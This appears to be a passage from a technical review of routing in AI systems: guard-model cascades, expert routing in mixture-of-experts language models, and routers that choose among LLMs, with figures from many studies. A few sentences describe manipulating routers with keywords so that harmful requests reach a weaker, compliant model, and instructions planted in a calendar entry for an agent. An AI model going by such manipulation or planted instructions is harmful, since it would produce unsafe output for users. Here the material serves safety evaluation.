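SafeRoute, the system in which a small trained network decides whether a small or a large guard model should judge an input, allows a more exact count. Lee and colleagues later corrected an error in how they had formatted the small model's inputs and reran all their experiments, and the figures here are the corrected ones. On 1,689 exchanges from the WildGuardMix benchmark, 282 of them harmful, the published precision and recall correspond to about these numbers of errors:

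| System | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (Llama Guard 3 1B) | 95 | 89 | 184 |
| Large model (Llama Guard 3 8B) | 107 | 37 | 144 |
| SafeRoute | 100 | 34 | 134 |
| Oracle routing | 73 | 22 | 95 |

Oracle routing escalates only the 89 exchanges (5.27%) that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right. This leaves the 95 errors that both models make. The large model makes 144 errors in total, so it gets 49 exchanges wrong that the small model gets right. Using the large model for everything therefore corrects 89 errors and adds 49, a net reduction of 40. SafeRoute achieves a net reduction of 50 while escalating only some exchanges.

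All of SafeRoute's gain on this benchmark comes from fewer false alarms. It misses 100 harmful exchanges, five more than the small model alone, because the large model is less sensitive. A builder who considers a miss twenty times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the small model here, even though SafeRoute has the higher F1 (0.731 versus 0.670). That builder could instead lower the large model's threshold, or flag an exchange if either model does. By these counts, the second option would leave only the 73 misses that both models share, with about 104 false alarms, but the large model would have to check every exchange that the small one clears.

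SafeRoute had a higher F1 than both of its models on four of six test sets. On the other two, OpenAI's moderation dataset and XSTest, it did better than the small model but worse than the large one. It escalated an average of 19.7% of inputs. Its average F1 was 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small model, about 0.750 for the large one and about 0.824 for oracle routing. SafeRoute therefore achieved a little over half of the improvement over the small model that oracle routing would have brought.

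Lee and colleagues also tried escalating whenever the small model was uncertain. They scored each method by how well it picked out the inputs that only the large model gets right. SafeRoute's average F1 on this task was 0.50, and the uncertainty rule's was 0.35. Adjusting the small model's probabilities with temperature scaling lowered the rule's score to 0.26. At the same cutoff, the rule then escalated many more inputs, often without benefit. Better calibration of the small model gives no information about whether the large model is right, which is the limitation of confidence rules that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe.

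The router's accuracy also depended on its input, the small model's final internal state, which contains much more information than a single score. When Lee and colleagues replaced this state with features from a separate text-reading model, the router fitted its training data but did poorly on new inputs. Giving the router both models' internal states improved its accuracy but made the system slower than using the large model for everything.

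With Granite Guardian as the large model, SafeRoute was again better than the uncertainty rule at picking which inputs to escalate, but the rule had a higher final F1 on XSTest (0.881 compared with 0.868) and HarmBench (0.845 compared with 0.835). The rule escalated more often, which took longer but was worthwhile on those two sets.

Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much routing errors can cost:

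$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{oracle}} + M\sqrt{p}$$

*R* is the expected loss, *p* is the share of inputs on which the router and the oracle choose different models, and *M* is the typical size (the root mean square) of the difference between the two models' losses. If the models nearly always give similar scores, *M* is small and even a poor router does little harm. If they often differ greatly, as LightGBM and Mamba do on unfamiliar attacks, the bound allows large losses. Because the bound grows with the square root of *p*, halving it requires removing three-quarters of the routing errors.

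### Testing the whole pipeline

Mamba's score of 0.981 on unfamiliar prompts accurately reflects its performance alone, but doesn't show that the cascade will send it only a fifth of those prompts. Finding such a failure requires an end-to-end test that runs every input through the real pipeline and scores only the final verdict.

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* tests its crop-damage system in both ways. One model decides whether a photograph of maize shows damage, and a second then diagnoses drought or weeds. The photographs come from an insurance scheme for small farms in Kenya. Missing damage could deny a farmer a payout, so the designers wanted the first model to catch at least 95% of damaged crops.

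In the stage-by-stage test, the second model had an F1 of 0.932 with both the real router and oracle routing. The figures had to be equal because the second model received the same 2,616 photographs of damaged crops both times. The study nevertheless concludes that, by this measure, improving the second model would help more than improving the routing.

In the end-to-end test, the first model wrongly cleared 58 damaged crops and sent 526 healthy ones to the second model, which misdiagnosed them. F1 averaged over the three answers (healthy, drought and weeds) was 0.767. Oracle routing would have classified every healthy crop correctly and left the second model's F1 at 0.893 for drought and 0.971 for weeds, for an average of about 0.955. Routing errors therefore lowered the average by about 19 points, although the stage-by-stage test had shown no loss from them. A single model that chose directly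 among the three answers scored 0.777 on a separate set of photographs from the same collection.

Raising the first model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the share of healthy crops sent to the second model from 55% to 31% and increased the end-to-end F1 to 0.821. But the share of damaged crops that the first model caught fell from 97.8% to 93.2%, below the required 95%. Neither change would have been visible in the second model's own score.

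A good end-to-end test of a guard cascade would also record which stage settled each input and run the strongest model on the inputs that earlier stages settled. For GuardChain, these records would give the exact number of confident misses and show whether the pattern filter's errors were false alarms. The extra runs are needed only during testing, so they do not reduce the savings in normal use.

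## Interventions on expert routing inside language models

In a mixture-of-experts language model, researchers can change the route of a single token, leave the rest of the model fixed, and measure the effect on the next prediction. They have found much better routes this way for many hard-to-predict tokens. It is less clear how many of those routes a router could choose without being given the correct answer.

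### Experts that do not run

A mixture-of-experts layer runs only the set *S* of the *k* experts with the highest scores, a rule called top-k routing. Its output *h* is the sum of their outputs *E*(*x*), weighted by *g*. Training adjusts each expert's score *s* according to its effect on the loss *C*, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Yoon and colleagues derive that effect:

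$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot \left(E_j(x) - h\right) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

For an expert that ran, the derivative shows whether moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. If an expert did not run, the model never computed its output, so the derivative is zero. This token's loss therefore would not raise the score of an expert that just missed the cutoff, even if that expert would have given the best prediction.

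Some models compute weights over all the experts before discarding most of them. In these models, the score of an expert that did not run slightly affects the loss, because it changes the other experts' weights. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for this case, which still includes outputs only from experts that ran.

Most training also includes a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Yoon and colleagues show that the gradient of a widely used penalty depends only on the router's probabilities and each expert's share of the tokens. The penalty can make a neglected expert run more often, but it contains no information about which tokens that expert would help.

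### Better routes for hard tokens

To test the routes directly, Yoon and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 100 hard problems from the MATH benchmark and kept one correct solution to each. For every token in a solution, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores in one layer, added random noise to the scores, and kept the top eight. They repeated this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes, each requiring the same amount of computation as the standard one. They ran the rest of the model with each route and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

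They grouped the tokens by the average of this probability over the 32 alternatives. Tokens above 0.9 were "confident", those at 0.5 or below were "fragile", and the rest were "ambiguous". These are the results for the model's final layer:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
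| Probability of next token, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The choice of route matters a great deal for fragile tokens, and the standard route is almost never the best one for them. For confident tokens, every route gives nearly the same prediction.

The gap for fragile tokens was 11.4 points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. This is probably because later layers can partly make up for a poor route in an early layer, but no layer follows the last one. In the final layers of three other models, the gap was 11.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It was between 19 and 21 points for Qwen3 on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

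Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens, but the rankings suggest something slightly different. A route picked at random from 33 would be the best 3% of the time and among the top ten 30% of the time. Qwen3's standard route was the best only 0.8% of the time but among the top ten 36.7% of the time, so it was usually middling rather than bad. This could happen if the sampled routes were variations on the standard one, some much better and some much worse. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, the standard route was among the top ten for 44.8% and 59.0% of fragile tokens, so those routers did better than chance.

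### How much of the gap is hindsight

The best of the 33 routes is identified only after the next token is known. If the probabilities from different routes varied randomly around the standard route's, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest would be about 20 points above it, even with nothing in the input to indicate which route that would be. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Yoon and colleagues found.

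The measure also counts only the solution's next token as correct. If that token is "so", a route that makes "thus" more likely scores lower, although either word would do. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the model reached the right token partly by luck.

To avoid relying on hindsight, they retrained the router, which then has to choose a route before the next token is known. They changed only the final layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. In about 2,200 correct solutions, they found high-loss tokens, sampled alternative routes, and trained the router to prefer the best alternative whenever it beat the current route. They then tested Qwen3 and GPT-OSS on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each. For most values of *K*, the chance of at least one correct answer in *K* attempts was slightly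 higher with the retrained router.

This is evidence that a router can learn some of the better choices, but the gain was small. The error bands reflect only random variation across repeated attempts at the same 90 problems, so they don't show how well the gain would carry over to other problems. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary loss would be a useful control, showing how much the comparison of routes contributed.

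The retrained router also left the gap about as large as before. On the original solutions, the gap for fragile tokens rose from 19.2 to 21.9 points. On solutions that Qwen3 wrote with the new router, it was 20.5 points, though the share of fragile tokens fell from 9.8% to 8.2%. Most of the gap may therefore be hindsight, or closing it may take more than one retrained router.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned whole models while varying the routes. Their method, ProbMoE, samples each token's set of experts at random, favoring experts with high scores, so those that would otherwise narrowly miss selection can also run during training. It updates the router using each expert's overall probability of selection, and the model still runs only *k* experts per token. ProbMoE outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on four of five tasks with each of two models. With OLMoE, accuracy on school mathematics problems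 rose from 45.9% to 50.2%. With a Qwen model, the mathematics score did not change, but the translation score rose from 30.0 to 39.2.

The same experiments suggest that training the router in the usual way during fine-tuning is sometimes worse than freezing it. With the Qwen model, freezing the router gave better results on six of seven measures, though some of the differences were tiny. With OLMoE, it gave better results on only two of the seven.

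Many routing decisions are near-ties. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, averaged Qwen3-30B-A3B's routing probabilities by rank. The averages fell steeply over the first few experts, but the fifth and thirty-second differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The model's cutoff, after the eighth expert, therefore separates experts with nearly equal probabilities. In five models, running only half the usual number of experts barely changed accuracy when the model gave its single most likely answer.

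Chen and colleagues used these near-ties to make repeated attempts at a question more varied. They always kept the top five experts and drew the other three at random from those ranked sixth to thirty-second. On graduate-level science questions, the share with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 85.4% to 91.9%. When a separate scoring method picked one of the 32 answers, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.6%. The second gain is smaller because the scoring method had to choose without knowing which attempts were correct.

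### Oracle routes for whole questions

Researchers have also searched for a better route for an entire question. In *C3PO*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) estimate the best possible result by adjusting the experts' routing weights, step by step, to raise the probability of the known correct answer. This form of oracle routing raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 14 points for DeepSeekMoE and 15 for OLMoE.

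The practical version of C3PO adjusts the model's routing weights for a new question without using that question's answer. It finds the three most similar questions in a collection of questions the model has already answered correctly, adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on those three, and uses the adjusted weights for the new question. Changing the weights in the last five layers of OLMoE worked better than changing them in all 16.

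*Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) presents a second method by the same researchers, RoMA, which makes the change permanent. RoMA retrains the routers in the last five layers so that they send similar questions along similar routes. It changes under 0.01% of the parameters and adds almost no computation when the model answers a question, while C3PO requires six to seven times as much computation per answer. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for C3PO and eight for RoMA.

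| Method and model | Original | Corrected | Oracle | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO, DeepSeekMoE | 66.4% | 74.4% | 80.8% | 56% |
| C3PO, OLMoE | 69.9% | 79.2% | 85.2% | 61% |
| RoMA, DeepSeekMoE | 66.6% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 60% |
| RoMA, OLMoE | 67.6% | 76.2% | 81.1% | 64% |
| RoMA, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0% | 79.5% | 83.8% | 56% |

The C3PO paper reports that its method reaches about 93% of the oracle's performance. This figure is the model's accuracy after correction divided by the oracle's accuracy, and the unmodified OLMoE already reaches 82% by the same measure.

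These gains are much larger than the one from retraining a single router, and neither method needs the correct answer to a new question. But some of the improvement comes from the extra labelled questions rather than from routing itself. Putting similar solved questions in the prompt raised OLMoE's average from 69.9% to 73.7%, about 40% of C3PO's gain. In the RoMA experiments, retraining the routers without the similarity rule added 1.8 to 4.0 points, compared with 5.5 to 8.6 for the full method. RoMA also improved results on school mathematics by 3 to 5 points, although its training questions included no mathematics.

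The oracle figures probably overstate the harm done by poor routing. Each search adjusts many weights to produce the correct answer, so it may push the model towards an answer that no sensible routing rule would have produced. Running the same search with a wrong answer as the target would be a simple check. If the model gave that wrong answer nearly as often as it gave the correct one in the original search, the oracle gap would mostly measure how easily the weights can steer the model.

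One of the RoMA comparisons supports this concern. When Li and colleagues trained routers using the oracle's own weights, the routers recovered only 41% to 53% of the gap, less than RoMA did in each of the three models. Many of the oracle's choices may therefore depend on the answer in ways that a router can't infer from the question.

### When the correct label does not help

Oracle routing can also mean giving the router the correct category of each input, which does not set an upper bound on performance. Pandey (2026), in *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, trained small models to predict an artificial time series that was chaotic at first, then oscillated regularly, and ended in noise. A model with four experts, trained with the correct label for each phase, had a prediction error of 0.0229, compared with 0.0200 for a model with one expert and a quarter of the internal capacity. With the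 labels, error fell by 65% in the chaotic phase but rose by 65% in the oscillating phase and by 17% in the noise.

The likely cause is that this model averages the rules by which its experts' internal states change over time. Averaging the rules for two oscillations of different frequencies produces an oscillation that dies away faster than either. Language models avoid this problem because they average the experts' outputs instead. The evidence is also weak. Even with the labels, the model used only two distinct experts for the three phases. In a separate comparison without oracle routing, the difference between four experts and one was not statistically significant over five training runs.

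Experts can adapt to a poor routing rule if they train with it from the start. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports 62 training runs with language models of about 80 million parameters. Five versions of a learned router gave nearly the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error), between 33.9 and 34.7. Arbitrary, unlearned rules raised perplexity by only about 1 to 2 points. These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who changed the routes after training. Average perplexity could also hide a large rise in error on the few fragile tokens.

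### Soft and Bayesian routing

Top-k routing discards the probability that the router gives to experts outside the chosen set. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) compares billion-parameter models that differ only in how the router turns scores into probabilities. Each layer had 27 experts and ran at most two per token. Layers discarded an average of 66% of the router's probability with softmax, the usual formula, and 15% with sparsemax, which gives many experts a probability of exactly zero. Softmax still had a slightly lower loss, 3.232 compared with 3.242.

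When Brogueira and colleagues restored discarded experts after training, running eight per token instead of two, the softmax model's loss rose by 0.58, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 44%. The sparsemax model's loss rose by only 0.02, mainly because most of the extra experts had a weight of zero. The softmax model's experts had been trained to work in pairs, so adding more changed the output in ways that the later layers had not been trained to handle.

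A softer cutoff can save some computation. *SoftMoE* (Zasada, Struski and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of experts vary from token to token. On one collection of web text, its model had a loss of 2.78 with an average of 1.73 experts per layer, while ordinary routing with two experts had a loss of 2.79. When training could also move experts between layers, the last three of the ten layers received about half of the experts. Experts below the cutoff still get no training signal, so this method does not solve the problem Yoon and colleagues describe.

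Bayesian methods represent the router's uncertainty explicitly. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) replace each token's fixed scores with a probability distribution over possible scores. In the best-calibrated version, the router draws 35 sets of scores, averages the resulting probabilities, and then picks the top *k* experts as usual. Results on a set of multiple-choice science questions were:

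| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Bayesian | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 74.6% | 74.0% | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Qwen | 80.4% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek | 80.2% | 80.0% | 0.168 | 0.054 |

The method added about 1% to Granite's computation. The confidence of the answers became far more reliable, but the answers themselves did not improve. Temperature scaling of the final answers might have achieved much of the same gain, and Li and Wicker did not include it among their baselines. (They did test a fixed temperature inside the router, which reduced Granite's calibration error to 0.107 but lowered its accuracy to 71.6%.)

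After fine-tuning Granite on the science questions, Li and Wicker also used the router's uncertainty, measured by the spread of its scores, to detect questions from other sources. The AUROC was 0.84 for medical questions and 0.83 for legal ones, compared with 0.68 for both using the standard router's probabilities. For easy science questions from another benchmark, the AUROC was only 0.61. A guard pipeline might use a similar signal to escalate inputs unlike those its router was trained on, but Li and Wicker tested only multiple-choice questions.

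Calibration can improve without any change to the router. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to model uncertainty in the experts' parameters and reports better calibration with competitive accuracy for two models. Poor calibration in these systems therefore has causes besides hard routing.

### What applies to guard models

The routing gap in a language model is weak evidence of how large the gap is in a guard pipeline. Qwen3 runs eight experts in each of its 48 layers, so a poor choice in one layer usually changes the output only a little, and later layers can partly compensate. A guard pipeline may run only one specialist, and if that specialist returns "none" for a harmful input, the input might not be checked again.

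The finding that softmax routers can discard two-thirds of their probability with no measurable loss in performance doesn't carry over to cascades of safety models either. Those routers' experts trained together under the same cutoff, so each could learn to compensate for what the others missed, whereas specialist guard models are usually trained separately. The experts inside a language model also have no thresholds of their own, so none of these experiments can show what happens when an input is sent to a specialist whose threshold was set for different material.

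Like a router inside a language model, a guard router trained on domain labels lacks a signal for which specialist would have judged an input correctly. It learns only which domain the input belongs to. This is much easier to fix in a guard pipeline because there are far fewer combinations to test. One layer of Qwen3 has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts, while five specialists have only 32 possible sets, including the empty one. A builder can run all five specialists on every labelled training conversation, see which sets give the right verdict, and train the router on the results, much as RouteGuard does with its overlapping specialists.

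An oracle score can overstate what better routing would achieve, because the oracle chooses specialists with hindsight. Suppose five useless specialists each flag 20% of all inputs at random. An oracle that knows the answer can catch a harmful input whenever at least one specialist flags it, which happens 67% of the time, and can avoid false alarms by choosing no specialist for harmless inputs. Oracle routing would therefore show 67% recall with no false alarms, although no real router could use these specialists to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. To find out how much of an oracle gap is recoverable, a builder has to train a router on the specialists' results and test it on new conversations.

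## Benchmarks and guarantees for routers that choose between language models

Many services use a router to choose between several general language models for each request. The router predicts how well each model would handle the request and sends it to the one with the best prediction, often after adjusting for price. Researchers have tested these routers on much more data than they have used to test guard pipelines, and several routers did worse than a single good model used for every request.

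### How benchmarks score a router

To build a benchmark, researchers run every model on every question and record which answers were right. They can then simulate any router by looking up the result of the model it chose. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 405,000 such results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes about 400,000 from 33 newer models on 21 datasets and uses them to compare ten routing methods.

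Router benchmarks compare each router with the best single model and with oracle routing, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, model B answers 60, and at least one of them is right on 82. A router that chooses between them improves accuracy only if it gets more than 70 right, and it cannot get more than 82.

When choosing among 13 leading models from 2025, the best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, the best single model, or matched GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

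When choosing among 20 small models, the four leading routing methods had similar accuracy, and all came close to a simple rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. This suggests that the methods mostly learn to recognize the type of question. One of the four just sorts questions into 64 clusters of similar text and uses past results to pick a model for each cluster.

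The gap to oracle routing was still large. On 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Random choice would have been right at most 15% of the time. Each model answered each question only once, so a lone correct answer may have been luck. Oracle routing benefits from such luck, as in the example of the five useless specialists, so the gap may overstate the room for better routers that Li and colleagues see in it.

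Training labels based on single runs are also unreliable. Suppose a small model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time and a large one 70%, with independent errors. If each model answers once, only the large one will be right 28% of the time, only the small one 18%, and both will be right or both wrong 54%. The training label therefore usually hides the large model's advantage and sometimes reverses it. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* (2026) examines this problem on graduate-level science questions. Rewording a prompt or sampling a new answer can change the label, which makes the router's decisions unstable too. Averaging labels over several wordings and samples reduced regret, the loss compared with the best available choice.

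### Routers that follow the topic

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested whether routers recognize a question's difficulty or only its topic. The test used three open-source routers trained on people's preferences between answers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and much smaller models as the weak one. These language models are now old, but the test mostly concerns the routers. Many of the questions, such as "Calculate 15 - 62", were so easy that the weak model could answer them just as well. The routers still sent 98% to 100% of the simple arithmetic questions and 92% to 100% of the simple coding questions to the strong model.

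Harmful requests, by contrast, mostly went to the weak model, Mistral-7B. Two of the three routers sent only 4% and 8% of them to GPT-4o, and the third sent 48%. This made the system less safe, because Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request in the test, while GPT-4o refused all of the plainly worded ones. Two commercial routers from Amazon, which choose between other pairs of models, sent 69.3% and 10% of harmful requests to their stronger model. The test used only 50 harmful requests, so these percentages are rough.

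Changing the threshold did not make the routers much more sensitive to difficulty. As the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of mathematics questions going to the strong model fell from 100% to 0%. The scores of these questions must therefore have been close together and a poor indicator of which questions were hard. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to requests on other topics, an average of 98% of the routing decisions changed. People can also manipulate routers by wording a request so that it goes to a less suitable model.

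### When the categories are new

A router that relies on topic may fail on topics missing from its training data. LLMRouterBench does not test this in its main comparison, because it splits questions at random, so the training and test sets cover the same datasets. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tests it for routers that try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Its main data are the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. For each model, a simple text classifier predicts the probability of a harmful answer, and the router picks the model with the lowest predicted probability.

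LLMRouterBench picks the best single model in hindsight, from the results on the evaluation data. A company can't do this, because it has to choose a model before the requests arrive. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore also added a second comparator, the model with the lowest harm rate (the share of requests that get a harmful answer) on the training data.

Under random splits, hindsight lowered the fixed model's harm rate by only 0.003 to 0.030, or 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. With whole categories held out of training, it lowered the rate by 0.045 to 0.113. The table shows harm rates from a similar run with held-out categories:

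| Models available | Fixed model, chosen in hindsight | Fixed model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

In every row, the router does worse than the hindsight choice and better than the realistic one, so whether it looks good depends on which of them it is compared with. But very little of its advantage over the realistic choice came from routing. After tuning, it sent all the held-out requests in a test to the same model in 99.5% of draws with two models and in every draw with more. Usually this was the model that would have been chosen from the training data. When it was a different one, the router was in effect choosing a fixed model by predicted instead of observed harm.

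Under random splits, the router used more than one model in 59% to 100% of draws, and its harm rate was 1.5 to 3.6 points below even that of the hindsight choice. Its classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.856 on familiar categories and 0.651 on new ones. A service whose traffic stays the same could therefore benefit from such a router.

The size of the hindsight effect varies widely. With two models and held-out categories, it was 4.5 points on these data but less than 0.8 points on each of six other safety datasets. Copyright requests account for much of the 4.5 points. Without them, the difference between held-out and random splits falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. The effect also depends on the judge. The main results count an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges labels it harmful. With all 44 models, using only one of those judges shrinks the effect from 11.3 points to 1.2. On LLMRouterBench's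 20 small models, hindsight made no difference, even with whole datasets held out, so it can't explain why routers gained so little there.

Routers that read only the user's request also cannot see harmful instructions that an agent reads later, such as the one in the calendar entry in the smart-lock example. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that even a perfect router that chose a model in advance would lower the harm rate by at most two points. One reason is that the safest available model already had a harm rate of 0.2%.

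### Equal AUROC, opposite results

A router's ranking accuracy alone does not show whether it will help. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated routers that chose among three models using scores with an AUROC of exactly 0.80. They varied only the shape of the score distributions, by changing how widely the scores for harmful answers were spread relative to those for harmless ones. The router's harm rate was 0.95 points below that of the best fixed model when the harmful scores were a quarter as spread out as the harmless ones, and 5.48 points above it when they were four times as spread out.

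This is probably because the router always picks the model with the lowest score, so errors at the bottom of the range do the most damage. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless answers, and a mean of 3.47 and a standard deviation of 4 for harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.80, but 8.6% of harmful answers score below −2, compared with 2.3% of harmless ones. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, nearly four-fifths of the answers scoring below −2 are harmful. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the AUROC at 0.80, but then almost no harmful answers score below −2.

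The two extremes differ by 6.4 points, more than twice the 2.7 points gained by raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 at equal spread. The fixed model in this simulation was again chosen in hindsight. A more realistic comparator would shift all the results in the router's favor by the same amount, so it could change which routers beat the fixed model but not the 6.4-point difference between the extremes. The results varied widely from one set of three models to another, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

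A builder should therefore measure how often a router is right when it acts, as well as its AUROC. For a router that sends inputs to specialists, this is how often the specialist it ranks first would have given the correct verdict, especially when the router's confidence is high.

### Acting less on an unsure router

If a router's predictions are unreliable, a builder can keep them but give them less weight. Bhatti and Vaddina do this by shrinking each prediction towards the model's average:

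$$s_i^{(\lambda)}(x) = \lambda\,p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{p}_i$$

Here *pᵢ*(*x*) is the predicted probability that model *i* will answer request *x* harmfully, and *p̄ᵢ* is its average over all requests. The router picks the model with the lowest *s*. When λ is 1, the router uses its predictions at full strength, and when λ is 0, it always picks the same model.

Suppose model A has an average predicted harm of 0.10 and model B 0.16. For one request, the router predicts 0.20 for A and 0.12 for B. At full strength (λ = 1), it picks B. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.15 for A and 0.14 for B, so it still picks B. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.120 and 0.152, so it picks A. At that setting, it would pick B only if it predicted that A's harm on this request would exceed B's by more than 0.24.

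In simulations with held-out categories, a full-strength router needed an AUROC of 0.786 with two models, or 0.684 with all 44, to match the fixed model chosen on training data. With shrinkage, it needed only 0.631 and 0.617. The real classifiers' AUROC of 0.651 meets the requirements with shrinkage but not those at full strength. But when Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ for the real router on held-out training categories, the best value was almost always 0, so the router ended up using one model.

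The formula applies the same λ to every request, so λ has to be a compromise when a router is reliable on some topics and poor on others. A value that depends on the request might work better. In one analysis with three models, overruling the fixed model raised the harm rate by 0.7 points on the lowest-risk requests and by 33 points on the highest-risk ones, where most models gave harmful answers. A router could overrule the fixed model less often on the riskiest requests, but it would first have to predict which those are. GuardChain's learned router failed at a similar task when it kept relying on confident scores for altered text.

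### A limit on errors among routed queries

Shrinkage can lower average harm, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) describes a router that does, under certain assumptions. It chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much per query. A violation is a query that the router sends to Mixtral and that Mixtral gets wrong, but GPT-4 would have gotten right. SafeRoute's training label marks the same kind of case for guard models.

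A small classifier reads the query and gives it a score *s*, its estimate of the probability that the cheap model is safe to use. Queries that score at least *t*\* go to the cheap model. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\Pr(\text{violation} \mid s(X) \ge t^*) > \alpha\big) \le \delta$$

The inner probability is the violation rate among queries sent to the cheap model. The outer probability is over the random sample of labelled examples the builder used to set *t*\*. With α at 0.20 and δ at 0.10, at least 90% of such samples would give a threshold with a true violation rate of 20% or less.

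To find *t*\*, Uddin and Bauer use labelled queries held out from the classifier's training. For each possible threshold, they count the violations above it and compute an upper confidence limit on the true violation rate. They choose the lowest threshold whose limit is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, every query goes to GPT-4.

| Test | Method | Sent to cheap model | Violation rate among those | Cost saved |
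|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (α = 30%) | Guaranteed threshold | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| School mathematics (α = 30%) | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| General knowledge (α = 20%) | Guaranteed threshold | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| General knowledge (α = 20%) | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The guaranteed thresholds stayed within both limits, while ordinary tuning exceeded one. But the results come from a single random split, and with this many test questions, sampling error alone could produce an excess of about 1.7 points. The classifier was also weak, since sending every query to Mixtral would have given violation rates of 35.4% and 21.6%, not much higher than the rates in the table. On the general-knowledge test, about 17% of all queries got a wrong answer that GPT-4 would have avoided.

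A safety filter would need a much lower limit, which requires more data. For a limit of 1% at 90% confidence, a builder needs at least 230 labelled examples above the threshold, with no violations among them. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,302.

The method's search for a threshold also has a weakness. The confidence limit is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but the search tries many and keeps the lowest that passes, so one may pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer found that the violation rate almost always fell as the threshold rose, which makes a lucky pass less of a concern but does not rule it out. They mention a stricter method that tests thresholds in a fixed order from the highest down, which avoids this problem if it stops at the first failure.

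### A guarantee for a set of models

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lets the router choose several models when it is unsure. The method takes any existing router's scores and keeps every model that scores well enough. It then runs all of these models and combines their answers, by majority vote or with weights.

RACER also adds an imaginary "null model", which counts as the only correct choice when every real model would be wrong. If *C*(*X*) is the chosen set and *G*′(*X*) is the set of correct choices, including the null model where it applies, the guarantee is

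$$\Pr\big(C(X) \cap G'(X) = \varnothing\big) \le \alpha$$

This probability is an average over both the labelled sample and the new query, so an unlucky sample can produce a router whose true risk is above α. In this respect the guarantee is weaker than Uddin and Bauer's. RACER uses *n* labelled queries to set the cutoff, choosing the strictest one for which (failures + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α. With 999 queries and α at 10%, it allows up to 99 failures. Hao and colleagues also prove that, for scores without ties, the true average risk is at least α − 2/(*n* + 1), so the sets are not much larger than they have to be.

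In 100 random splits of each of four benchmarks, the risk stayed close to the target of 10%. A separate test measured the accuracy of the final answers, with α and the method of combining answers tuned on validation data:

| Router | Average accuracy alone | With RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| RouterDC | 60.9% | 62.1% |

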